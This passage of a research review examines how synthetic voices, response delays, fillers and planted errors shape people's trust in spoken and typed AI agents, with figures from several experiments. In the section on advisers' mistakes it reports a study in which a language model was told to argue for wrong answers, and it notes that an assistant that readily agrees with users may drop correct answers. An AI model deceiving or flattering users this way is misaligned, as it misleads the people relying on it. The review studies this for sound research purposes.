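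The word "I" had narrower effects. Cohn and colleagues suggest that it may have made the chatbot sound like an expert when discussing medications but more like someone giving an opinion when discussing careers, though they acknowledge that the first part of this explanation is speculative. Participants may also have stopped noticing an opening phrase that they encountered 20 times, whereas the voice continued throughout each answer.

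Participants who saw the system as more human also rated it as more trustworthy. But the voice made the system seem more human without detectably changing its overall trustworthiness rating, so the correlation may not mean that human-likeness creates trust. A simpler explanation is that people who readily see machines as human also readily trust them. This could also explain the correlation for service robots.

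### When synthetic speech sounds human

By 2025, human voices no longer scored higher than synthetic ones in every comparison. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues asked 180 British listeners to rate, from 1 to 7, how trustworthy 12 speakers sounded. Six speakers were people, who read three short sentences in their normal voices and then again while trying to sound trustworthy. The other six were commercial synthetic voices with British, Nigerian and Indian accents. The listeners and the human speakers were White, Black and South Asian in equal numbers.

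Listeners rated the synthetic voices higher than the normal human ones. The gap was about half a point for White speakers, 1.0 for South Asian speakers and 1.3 for Black speakers. When the human speakers tried to sound trustworthy, the researchers detected no overall difference between human and synthetic voices (p = 0.35). The abstract reports that listeners rated the human voices higher in this second comparison, but in the detailed results only the White speakers were rated higher than the synthetic voices.

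Sound quality may explain part of the synthetic voices' lead over normal human speech, because the human speakers recorded themselves at home with their own microphones, while the synthetic clips came straight from the software. Speed may also have mattered, since listeners tended to rate slower speech as less trustworthy. In his normal voice, one of the men took 2.7 seconds on average to say a seven-syllable sentence, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 seconds for the synthetic voices.

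Listeners also gave higher ratings to voices with higher pitch, less jitter and shimmer, and more noise. The higher ratings for noisier voices don't fit a general preference for clean, steady voices. With only 12 speakers, the pattern may come from one or two people whose voices listeners liked for other reasons.

Listeners who disliked the idea of interacting with robots gave slightly lower ratings to all the voices, including the human ones, so their answers about robots may have reflected a broader reluctance to trust.

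People don't always prefer to talk to the voice that sounds most human. Girard and colleagues took 120 replies from calls in which actors improvised as customer-service representatives, then had six commercial systems speak the same words in eight voices each. Listeners heard the customer and then two versions of the reply over a simulated phone line. One group chose which agent sounded more like a real person, and another chose which agent they would prefer to talk to.

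The two groups ranked the systems differently. A system made by Rime had a 68 percent chance of beating an average system on human-likeness, and Google's had a 33 percent chance. Both had a 49 percent chance on preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, listeners comparing the two directly would pick Rime's as the more human about 81 percent of the time but would be equally willing to talk to either.

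Listeners asked which voice sounded more human chose the synthetic voice over the actor's own recording 19 percent of the time. Listeners asked which voice they would rather talk to chose the synthetic one 36 percent of the time. For the most popular system, made by Cartesia, that figure was 49 percent. Both groups tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, but only the group choosing whom to talk to clearly favoured livelier pitch. Girard and colleagues point out that a bored representative may sound entirely human and still not be the one customers prefer.

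These choices measure preference, not trust, because listeners had no reason to ask whether the agent was right. However, voices from the same system varied about three-quarters as much as the systems themselves. If a trust study compares one natural voice with one robotic voice, the result may therefore depend on those particular voices and have little to do with naturalness. Kühne and colleagues used one voice of each kind, Cohn and colleagues used only one voice in total, and Haresamudram and colleagues used four voices and two bodies.

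Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether listeners can recognise synthetic speech. They gave 47 American listeners five real clips, five fully synthetic clips and ten that mixed the two, and asked them to mark any passages that sounded artificial. The listeners marked only 8 percent of the speech in the fully synthetic clips, compared with 4 percent in the real ones.

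When the researchers combined the marks into a majority verdict, all five fully synthetic clips were judged "partly synthetic". A clip counted as fully synthetic only if the marks covered more than 70 percent of it. Listeners rated the five synthetic clips as more mechanical, less clear and harder to understand than the real ones, so they could hear differences, but they often failed to recognise them as signs of synthesis. A label saying that a clip came from a verified source made no detectable difference overall.

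These results limit how far the older findings apply. The claim that people trust human voices more than synthetic ones came largely from comparing human voices with obviously artificial ones, and Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues have found an exception. Findings about delivery seem to have held up better. In 2020 listeners complained about odd pauses and flat intonation, and in 2026 they still preferred fewer pauses between clauses and livelier pitch.

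Current voices may also be humanlike enough to test the uncanny valley properly. According to Alipour and colleagues, the stricter standard for such a test requires at least five levels of human-likeness, with human-likeness and eeriness rated separately. Girard and colleagues covered enough levels by comparing six systems and human actors, but they asked about preference, not eeriness.

Listeners could usually tell which of two recordings was the actor's, but a caller hears only one voice and has no actor to compare it with. If she takes the agent for a person, she may trust its answer about her medicines as she would trust a pharmacist's. Cohn and colleagues' participants were told they were rating "the system", so their answers can't show how a caller would react if she thought she was talking to a person.

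### Intelligibility, accent and pleasantness

Natural voices are often easier to understand, and this could explain some of the trust that researchers attribute to naturalness. A caller who can't tell whether the agent said "four hours" or "five hours" has good reason to doubt the answer, however human the voice sounds. The human voice in Kühne and colleagues' study was both more natural and easier to understand, so their main comparison can't separate the two effects. Of their two synthetic voices, Watson was slightly easier to understand than Sophia (5.10 against 4.86 out of 7), while Sophia sounded slightly more human (3.00 against 2.72). Listeners' ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the two, but any effect on trust would be hard to detect with differences this small.

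Cohn and colleagues provide better evidence that intelligibility isn't the whole explanation. All their participants could read the answers on the screen, but those who also heard them rated them as more accurate. The voice may have helped in other ways, such as holding their attention. Girard and colleagues reduced differences in sound quality by using the same words, volume and simulated phone line for every clip, but they didn't test how well listeners understood the clips.

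Accent is also different from naturalness, because both human-sounding and robotic voices can have a Nigerian or a standard British accent. In Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues' experiment, all three groups of listeners rated White human speakers as more trustworthy than Black and South Asian ones, but ratings of the British, Nigerian and Indian synthetic voices did not differ significantly. The experiment had only one man and one woman for each ethnic group, so the result for human speakers may reflect ethnicity, accent or the individual speakers.

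Other research on accent is mixed. In a simulated hiring exercise in the United States, raters of various backgrounds found native English speakers more trustworthy than candidates with Mandarin accents. Singaporean Chinese listeners trusted speakers from mainland China more. Torre and colleagues found that players invested more money with a synthetic voice that had a standard southern British accent than with ones that had regional accents, but only when the returns were good.

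Pleasantness is harder to separate from trust, partly because speech researchers measure both with the same questionnaire. The one that Kühne and colleagues drew on includes the question "Did the voice appear to be trustworthy?" alongside questions about how pleasant and enthusiastic the voice was. Listeners who answer yes may mean only that they like how the voice sounds. When Kühne and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, a synthetic voice's pleasantness and trustworthiness both predicted how much people liked it, pleasantness more strongly. Its naturalness and human-likeness did not detectably improve the prediction.

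An experimenter could isolate naturalness by changing only the pitch movement or pauses in a single recording and checking that listeners can still write down every word. Repeating this with many voices and accents would reduce the influence of any one speaker. Listeners would also need to decide whether to follow advice that might be wrong. Becker and colleagues introduced this possibility by giving wrong advice in natural voices.

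## Experiments on how long the agent takes to answer

Most experiments on delay have measured how people feel about the wait, and few have measured whether they believe the answer. People think less of a spoken agent that takes about six seconds to reply, but a typed chat assistant that takes nine seconds can seem more thoughtful than one that takes two.

### Gaps between human speakers

In ordinary conversation, the next speaker usually starts within a fraction of a second. *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoid talking over each other and keep silences short. They answered yes-or-no questions after 208 milliseconds on average. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign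 language conversations*.

Other studies report a wider range of gaps between speakers. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages in which the average gap was 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, take about three-quarters of a second to answer a question. Gaps also vary a great deal within a language. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews Dutch, English and Swedish recordings in which speakers overlapped at about 40 percent of changes of speaker, and 70 to 82 percent of changes happened before half a second of silence had passed.

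A fifth of a second is too short to think of an answer. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that finding a word and preparing to say it takes at least 600 milliseconds, so people have to start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. A turn-based agent waits until it judges that the user has finished.

People also read meaning into the pause before a reply. In Stivers and colleagues' recordings, answers that confirmed something came faster than answers that denied it. Kendrick and Torreira found that replies that took 0.7 seconds or more were more likely to be unwelcome, such as refusals, according to Lavnikevich's (2026) master's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*. Matzinger and colleagues found that listeners judged people who paused longer to be less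 knowledgeable and less confident. In a study by Templeton and colleagues, gaps of more than two seconds felt awkward between strangers, but friends associated them with closeness. If callers interpret a machine's pauses the same way, a three-second pause will probably suggest doubt more often than careful thought.

### The delay budget

A cascade's delay is the sum of several smaller ones:

L = e + r + m + s + n

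Here L is the response latency, e is the time the agent takes to decide that the user has finished speaking, and r is the time the recogniser takes to complete the transcript. m is the time the language model takes to produce its first words, s is the time the synthesiser takes to turn them into sound, and n is the network delay.

Developers reduce the total delay by streaming, in which each stage passes on the first part of its output before finishing the rest. The synthesiser can speak the opening words while the language model is still writing the end of the answer, so a long answer need not start later than a short one. Searching the web or reasoning at length does delay the start, because the agent does this before it speaks. Agents most need to search or reason at length for medical, legal and financial questions, so they may be slowest to answer the most important questions.

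*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascaded agent that took 1.47 seconds on average to respond, about seven times the typical gap between speakers in human conversation. This figure excludes the time an agent would need to detect that the user had finished speaking, because users pressed a button when they were done.

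*Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measured response delay in both designs, using an Amazon system that lets managers rehearse difficult conversations aloud. The single speech model had a median delay of 1.4 seconds, and its slowest 1 percent of answers took 2.8 seconds or more. For the cascade, the figures were 4.2 and 7.6 seconds. If delays in different turns are independent, a manager who takes ten turns with either design has about a one in ten chance of getting at least one answer from its slowest 1 percent.

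Maslych and colleagues' system was also a cascade, so a four-second wait depends on which recogniser, language model and synthesiser the developers choose, and is not inherent in the design. Wu and colleagues still deployed the slower system because it was better at playing the employee that the manager had to talk to. More than 40,000 managers used it in six months, but nobody tried the faster version alongside it, so Wu and colleagues can't say whether the delay put people off.

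### Long delays in spoken conversation

Maslych and colleagues used their system to test delay. Fifty-four people, most of them young adults at a university, wore virtual-reality headsets and talked with nine animated characters in a shop, a hotel and a museum. They returned a shirt, checked into a room and collected material for a school assignment. They could say what they liked, and a language model wrote the characters' replies.

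Each character answered after about 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. While the participant waited, the character either did nothing, showed a spinning icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Every participant experienced all nine combinations of delay and filler, and the researchers varied which character had which combination.

After each conversation, participants rated six statements on a five-point scale. The table shows effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors.

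| What participants rated | Effect of delay | Effect of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of response | 0.422 | 0.081 |
| Engagement | 0.107 | 0.022 |
| Good impression | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| Discomfort | 0.021 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Competence | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Willingness to talk again | 0.074 | 0.011 (not significant) |

Participants noticed the delays, but their other ratings changed much less than their ratings of speed. When the characters gave no filler, participants rated them as significantly less competent with a 6.5-second delay than with a 1.5-second delay, and were also less engaged and less willing to talk again. At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character that had answered in 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. If delay had made no difference, each number would have been about 18.

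Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above four seconds spoil the experience, but their data don't show exactly where the limit is. Ratings of speed had already dropped at 4.0 seconds. Ratings of competence differed significantly only between the shortest and longest delays, so they could have fallen anywhere in that range.

The study had no dedicated trust scale. The nearest item was "This agent was reliable, competent, and interactive", which combines three qualities in one rating. Participants who gave a lower rating only because a 6.5-second wait made the agent less interactive would appear to doubt its competence. Participants also had nothing to lose if the shop clerk was wrong about the shirt. The experiment is good evidence that long silences make a spoken agent less pleasant to talk to, but weak evidence that they make people doubt its answers.

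### Fillers

At delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, participants rated the character as faster when it filled the wait with a gesture and a "hmm" than when it stood silent, although the answer took just as long. They were asked how soon the agent began to respond "meaningfully", to discourage them from counting the "hmm" as the response. The icon and processing sound had no detectable benefit over silence, and two participants at first took the icon for a system error.

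Maslych and colleagues found no significant difference in competence ratings between spoken fillers and silence at any of the three delays, although filler type had a small overall effect on those ratings. They corrected for 36 comparisons, which makes small differences hard to detect. Still, 35 of the 54 participants ranked spoken fillers first for future systems, and only 7 preferred no filler.

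What an agent says to fill a delay may affect how people judge it. In earlier studies that Maslych and colleagues cite, "uh" could make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while a phrase such as "let me think", said with a gesture, covered the delay without this effect.

Newer agents can fit the filler to the question. In *Thinking While Speaking*, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to talk and a large one to reason. Both receive the user's words, and the small model starts to reply at once. If its speech is about to run out and the large model has sent nothing, the system gives it a silence marker, which prompts another phrase based only on the conversation so far. When part of the large model's answer arrives, the small model rewords it and says it.

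Eighteen people tried this system in live conversation. They rated it significantly more responsive than leading large models working alone and ranked it about equal to them overall. Srinivas and colleagues report response times in milliseconds, but they measure only from the end of transcription to when the text joins the synthesiser's queue. This interval covers only m, one of the five parts of the delay budget.

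A filler can be wrong if it says too much. Suppose the woman with the cold asks about her two medicines. "Let me check those two" makes no claim about them, but "those are usually fine, let me check" answers her question before the large model has produced an answer. If the large model's answer is different, the agent has to correct itself, and Srinivas and colleagues cite evidence that repeated corrections damage trust, especially in speech. To reduce this risk, they rejected training examples in which the small model used a name that came from neither the user nor the large model. They asked users about latency, clarity, satisfaction and five other qualities, but not about trust.

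Maslych and colleagues worry that human-like fillers might make people less inclined to check an answer. They suggest using a plainer signal, or none, where accuracy matters more than whether people like the agent. Neither experiment tested whether fillers have this effect.

### When a wait looks like thought

Most of the evidence that a slow answer can seem better, as the effort heuristic predicts, comes from typed chat and written descriptions.

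In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American adults do three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague, with a typed chat assistant. The assistant's first words appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after each message, and each participant experienced only one of these delays. All participants used GPT-4o.

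Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. Usefulness ratings were higher at 9 seconds (6.44) than at 2 (6.19), but did not increase further at 20. These differences are about a third of a point or less. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 percent took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing, and 14 percent suspected a technical problem. Some who waited 20 seconds wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

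Tan and colleagues detected no rise in trust to match the rise in thoughtfulness. Delay had no detectable effect on how far people agreed with the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant". Average agreement was between 5.80 and 6.19 in every group, which left little room for an increase. Delay also had no detectable effect on how often people copied or pasted text, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring reliance.

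*Hear You in Silence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another typed-chat experiment, varied the pauses within a conversation. The researchers analysed ten videos of counselling sessions and built an agent that imitated the counsellors' timing. It answered requests for information immediately, paused for two or three seconds before asking someone to clarify, and could wait up to 16 seconds when a user described something painful. Twenty-five people discussed a career problem and a relationship problem with this agent. Another 25 used one that always replied as soon as it could.

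In the career conversation, affective trust averaged 5.45 out of 7 with the pauses and 4.73 without them (p = 0.024). The difference was not significant in the relationship conversation, and cognitive trust did not differ significantly in either. One participant said the agent's advice about checking a partner's phone was more convincing because it had taken longer to answer. Others found the slowness frustrating because they expected a machine to be quick.

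The pauses may not have caused the rise in affective trust. The agent that paused also had different instructions, and its screen displayed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly", while the other agent's displayed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in meaning between the two agents' replies, but their method is better at detecting a change of subject than a change of tone. One of the three statements about affective trust also asked whether the agent's pace felt caring, so part of the score was a rating of the pauses. A single p-value of 0.024 is also weak evidence, because participants rated six qualities in two conversations.

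The effect of a slow answer may depend on how hard people think the task is. Lavnikevich describes seven studies by Efendić and colleagues, in which participants read about predictions such as sales forecasts. Participants considered slow predictions more accurate if a person had made them, but less accurate if an algorithm had. Efendić and colleagues attribute this to a belief that prediction is hard for humans and easy for computers. When they varied the difficulty of the task directly, response time affected judgements of humans and algorithms in much the same way.

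Kim and colleagues found something similar with recordings and screenshots of ChatGPT recommending places to visit. People preferred a fast answer when it listed 4 destinations, but not when it listed 30. Older experiments with typed chatbots gave conflicting results. In 1999 Moon found that messages were most persuasive after a delay of 5 to 10 seconds, but participants in a 2007 study by Holtgraves and colleagues rated a chatbot as more reliable when it answered in 1 second than in 10.

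Park and colleagues came closer to measuring reliance. According to Jiang and colleagues, Park's group found that people trusted an algorithm more and followed its advice more often when it answered slowly, provided that the advice was accurate. That condition is important because slowness would increase overreliance if it also made people follow bad advice.

These findings don't justify slowing down a voice agent. People waiting for a typed answer can look at something else and don't expect it within a fifth of a second, but a caller who hears nine seconds of silence may think the call has dropped.

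### Whether people believe a slow answer

Lavnikevich tested the effort heuristic in text and speech by asking people whether they believed each answer from a simulated AI. The experiment used 100 questions with prepared answers. Half the answers were wrong, and Lavnikevich told participants this beforehand. Simple questions asked for a fact, such as which planet has the shortest day (the prepared answer was Saturn, but the correct one is Jupiter). Complex questions asked for an explanation, such as why metal feels colder than wood.

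Thirty-six people used a typed chat, and 34 others used a voice version. The voice users read each question aloud, pressed a button and heard a synthetic voice answer after 0.4 or 6 seconds. They then had seven seconds to say whether they believed the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that participants believed.

| Modality | Simple, 0.4 s | Simple, 6 s | Complex, 0.4 s | Complex, 6 s |
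|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (36 people) | 62.5 | 60.1 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Voice (34 people) | 67.0 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 68.7 |

If the effort heuristic holds, a long delay should make people more likely to believe complex answers and less likely to believe simple ones. The text results were in that direction, but the interaction between delay and difficulty was not significant (p = 0.168). In the voice version, people believed slightly fewer answers of both kinds after the long delay, but neither the interaction (p = 0.569) nor the overall effect of delay (p = 0.205) was significant.

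These null results do not rule out a small effect. Averaged over simple and complex questions, the share of answers that voice users believed was 2.3 percentage points lower after a six-second delay. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 points lower to about 1 point higher. Delay is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on belief in this setting.

Lavnikevich also looked at whether delay matters more when people can't easily judge an answer. In the text version, the predicted pattern was clearest in the third of questions whose answers people believed at middling rates. Lavnikevich then predicted the same result for voice before testing it, so the voice version is the fairer test. Only half of the pattern appeared. A long delay reduced belief in the simple answers from 71.9 to 64.5 percent, but belief in the complex ones stayed at about 69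 percent. Among the least believable complex answers, the long delay lowered belief by nearly ten points, the opposite of what the effort heuristic predicts.

Voice users' general readiness to believe the AI is more striking than any effect of delay. They believed 68.2 percent of its answers, though they knew that half were wrong. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this figure is the average of R, the percentage of right answers they believed, and W, the percentage of wrong ones:

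(R + W) / 2 = 68.2, so W = 2 × 68.2 − R

R cannot be more than 100, so W must be at least 136.4 − 100 = 36.4. Participants must therefore have believed more than a third of the wrong answers, even if they believed every correct one.

The actual figure was much higher, because they rejected many correct answers. Voice users believed 74.5 percent of the right answers and 61.8 percent of the wrong ones. Their judgements were correct 56.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Text users did slightly better, believing 72.6 percent of the right answers and 56.6 percent of the wrong ones. The voice may have made the answers more convincing, and one participant said they were persuaded by how confident it sounded. But different people took part in the two versions, and the voice users couldn't reread the answers.

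Participants in this experiment could believe an answer without really relying on it, because they lost nothing by being wrong. The time limit also pushed some of them to guess. Most voice users said the exchange did not feel like a real conversation, which is understandable because they were reading questions from a screen. A six-second pause might matter more to a caller asking her own question.

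### Answers that come too early

An agent can also answer too soon, before the user has finished speaking. None of these experiments could test this, because the agent answered only after users signalled that they had finished. They pressed a button in the experiments by Maslych and colleagues and by Lavnikevich, and "send" in the typed chats.

Silence alone is a poor sign that someone has finished speaking. People often pause for a fifth of a second in the middle of a sentence, which is as long as the usual gap between speakers. Raising a turn detector's threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds of silence would prevent some interruptions, but it would add half a second of delay to each turn. The best threshold also depends on who is talking. About half the silences in the Garrwa recordings that *Expanded transition spaces* discusses lasted more than 0.9 seconds, so a detector with either threshold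 would often interrupt these speakers.

A little overlap does no harm, since people often overlap when they talk. Their overlaps are usually very short, and in the Dutch recordings the most common length was less than a twentieth of a second. But an agent that starts in the middle of a sentence is answering a question the caller hasn't finished asking. Suppose the woman with the cold says "Can I take a cold remedy with my blood pressure tablets", stops to read the packet, and adds "if it has a decongestant in it?" If the agent says yes while she is reading, its answer may be right for some cold remedies and wrong for hers. She could easily think the agent doesn't know enough about medicines, when in fact it answered too soon.

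If the agent starts answering before a user has finished her question, she can try to correct it by talking over it, which engineers call barging in. In Wu and colleagues' cascade, the software monitors for speech while the agent is talking. When it detects the user's voice, it stops the audio, deletes the unspoken part of the reply from the conversation history and treats the new speech as a separate turn. The history then contains the first half of her question, a fragment of an answer and the second half, and the language model has to infer that the two halves belong together.

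## Experiments on wrong and invented answers

A false answer can lower someone's trust only if they realise it is false, and callers often can't tell. If the agent wrongly tells the woman with the cold that she can take both medicines, she may feel fine the next morning and never find out. Researchers plant errors in an agent's answers and record whether people believe them and whether they rely on the agent less afterwards. Most of these experiments, including the most thorough, used typed chat.

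### Why spoken errors are hard to notice

People seem likely to miss errors in speech because they can't reread a suspicious sentence, agents seldom read out their sources, and a synthetic voice can sound just as confident when the answer is false. Researchers have directly compared listening with reading, but they know much less about the effects of spoken sources or a confident voice.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, compared three formats in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants read an encyclopedia page, watched a chatbot type out its answer, or heard a voice agent speak. The information was the same in all three formats. Half the answers contained errors, such as advising people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

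People rated accurate answers as more credible than flawed ones, but the difference was smaller when they listened to the voice agent than when they read the encyclopedia (p < 0.001 in the first experiment and p = 0.008 in the second). This effect was small, and part of it may come from the conversational format rather than from sound. People told accurate answers from flawed ones better with the text chatbot than with the voice agent in the first experiment, but not detectably better in the second.

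Participants said they trusted encyclopedias as a source more than either kind of agent. Yet they found the same statements more credible from the voice agent than on the encyclopedia page. They were watching someone else's question being answered, so they couldn't ask the agent to explain or repeat anything.

Designers can make speech less fleeting by letting users replay it. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) built a talking map for blind and partially sighted people that repeats its last answer when the user taps a key. Blind users often check a spoken answer by asking a sighted person or trying a second device, and Liu and colleagues point out that the speech has ended by then. Their agent matched the reference answers on 83 percent of 393 test questions, so about one answer in six would have needed correcting.

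*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers from language models, but also that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer. A caller who hears "according to the manufacturer's leaflet" gets the reassurance of a source but can't look at it. No one seems to have tested the effect of reading sources aloud.

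The evidence on confident delivery is mostly observational. *Look at Me When I Talk to You* (2021), which draws on videos of people using Amazon's Alexa, reports that Alexa stated wrong answers so definitely that people took longer to realise something had gone wrong. The study did not compare Alexa with a more hesitant version, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Speech synthesis can also introduce an error into a correct answer. For example, a language model can produce the right flight number and the synthesiser can then drop a digit, which a developer who reads only the transcript would miss. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, scores such errors separately by comparing the audio with the intended text.

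Repeating a request back to the caller is an unreliable safeguard against recognition errors. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) describes a study in which people missed about half of these errors when a synthetic voice read the text at 200 words a minute. A caller asking for a cold remedy might hear the agent name the wrong one and not notice.

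### What people learn from an adviser's mistakes

Jones and colleagues tested whether people adjust to an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window and answered those again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

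In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the percentage of participants who adopted its answer in that conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI adviser, participant unsure | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
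| 2: AI adviser, participant unsure | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: AI adviser, participant sure and correct | Yes | 67 | Not tested | 21 |
| 3: AI adviser, participant sure and correct | No | 38 | Not tested | 48 |
| 4: AI adviser, participant sure | Yes | 90 | 55 | Not tested |
| 4: Human adviser, participant sure | Yes | 51 | 45 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They relied less on the adviser that had been wrong, but 61 percent still followed it after four errors in a row. In a survey at the end, participants who had this adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

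Jones and colleagues made the adviser's task hardest in the third experiment, with 420 students. The final question was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The percentages for this experiment therefore measure overreliance, which was highest when feedback had shown the adviser to be right four times.

Trusting an adviser that has been right every time is reasonable, but it makes the adviser's next mistake more dangerous. Without feedback, the difference between the reliable and unreliable advisers was not significant (p = 0.35), so this result doesn't show that bad advisers are more persuasive than good ones.

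Some participants in the third experiment received a one-line message stating an answer instead of a conversation. They followed it 17 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the conversations. With feedback, the message's record still mattered. If it had always been right, 25 percent followed it, compared with 6 percent if it had always been wrong. People may therefore learn from an adviser's record much as they would from any other clue, without building a relationship with the adviser.

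Participants without feedback resisted some false claims. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, an adviser that disagreed with them changed their minds 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Yet they relied on the unreliable adviser just as readily in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. People may therefore reject a false answer without relying any less on the agent that gave it.

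People also resisted false claims mainly when they were confident in their own answer. Across the experiments, advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with participants who were 90 percent sure, and about 1 point with those who were 50 percent sure. Callers usually ask about things they don't know, so they are more like the less confident group. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were no better at resisting false claims.

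The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human advisers, who were other participants. People followed the AI's advice more often overall (83 percent versus 65 percent). They did so even in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used far more mathematics.

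On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78 and 63 percent for the AI. This suggests that arguing for a falsehood lowered the AI's success rate less, although the difference between the two drops was not significant. The human advisers were also a low standard to beat, because they had to defend an assigned answer on subjects they often knew little about. They made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they were defending a true answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The result is therefore little evidence of whether people would trust an AI over a pharmacist.

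The AI's errors were deliberate, unlike hallucinations. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to defend a false claim and may drop it when the user objects. Even these advisers gave up their position in 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to argue for a falsehood, compared with only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Challenging an answer may therefore sometimes expose an error, but an assistant that readily agrees with its users could also abandon a correct answer.

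All of these conversations were typed, so participants could scroll back through the argument. Callers can't, and Anderl and colleagues' results suggest that they would catch fewer errors. But a long argument full of calculations may be less persuasive when people have to follow it by ear. The finding that people need feedback is the most likely to apply to speech, because the feedback came from outside the conversation. A general warning seems a poor substitute. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong, and Lavnikevich's voice users believed 68.2 percent of answers even though they knew that half were false.

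*Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) varied the reliability of a spoken assistant and found that people trusted the more reliable version more and spoke differently to it. Given two sets of recordings from the same person, a program identified the set recorded with the more reliable version up to 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Expert listeners given the same task hardly agreed with one another.

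### How harm can grow while trust stays level

Suppose a user accepts 95 percent of an agent's right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. If 10 of the agent's 100 answers are wrong, she accepts 8 wrong answers. If 30 are wrong, she accepts 24, three times as many, even though she still accepts wrong answers at the same rate.

The total number of answers she accepts hardly changes:

A = 95(1 − e) + 80e = 95 − 15e

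Here A is the number of answers she accepts out of 100, and e is the share of answers that are wrong. When 10 of the 100 answers are wrong, she accepts 93.5 on average, and when 30 are wrong, she accepts 90.5. A researcher who recorded only how often she followed the agent would see a drop of three percentage points and miss that the share of her accepted answers that are wrong rose from about 9 percent to 27 percent.

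Her stated trust may barely change either. She rejects only 2 errors in the first case and 6 in the second, and she may not think much about those. She takes the other errors for good answers.

The 15 in the equation is the gap between her two acceptance rates, which measures how well she separates right answers from wrong ones. Lavnikevich's voice users had a gap of 12.7 points, so the example assumes slightly better judgement than they showed. It also assumes that her acceptance rates stay fixed as errors become more common. Feedback could make her more suspicious of the agent, but she might then reject more of its right answers too.

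### Which failures cost voice assistants the most trust

Before voice assistants used large language models, many of their failures were obvious. For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 examples of failures from 107 users of assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, and sorted them into 12 kinds. They then asked 268 people to imagine each kind of failure happening with an assistant they had used before.

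Participants rated their confidence in the assistant's ability and benevolence from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings for seven of the failures.

| What went wrong | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| It misread an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| It woke up when nobody had called it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| It responded too late | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| It gave wrong information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
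| It misheard a word | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| It didn't wake up when called | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| It captured more than the request, for instance by listening on | 38.5 | 47.0 |

People were most forgiving when they could see why the assistant had made the mistake. One user asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the fighter, and the assistant said when the whisky company was founded. Baughan and colleagues think the failures at the bottom of the table damaged trust so much because they wasted people's time.

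Wrong information did the most damage to integrity, with an average rating of 53.6. Baughan and colleagues measured integrity by asking whether the assistant would avoid harming its users, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean people thought the assistant was dishonest.

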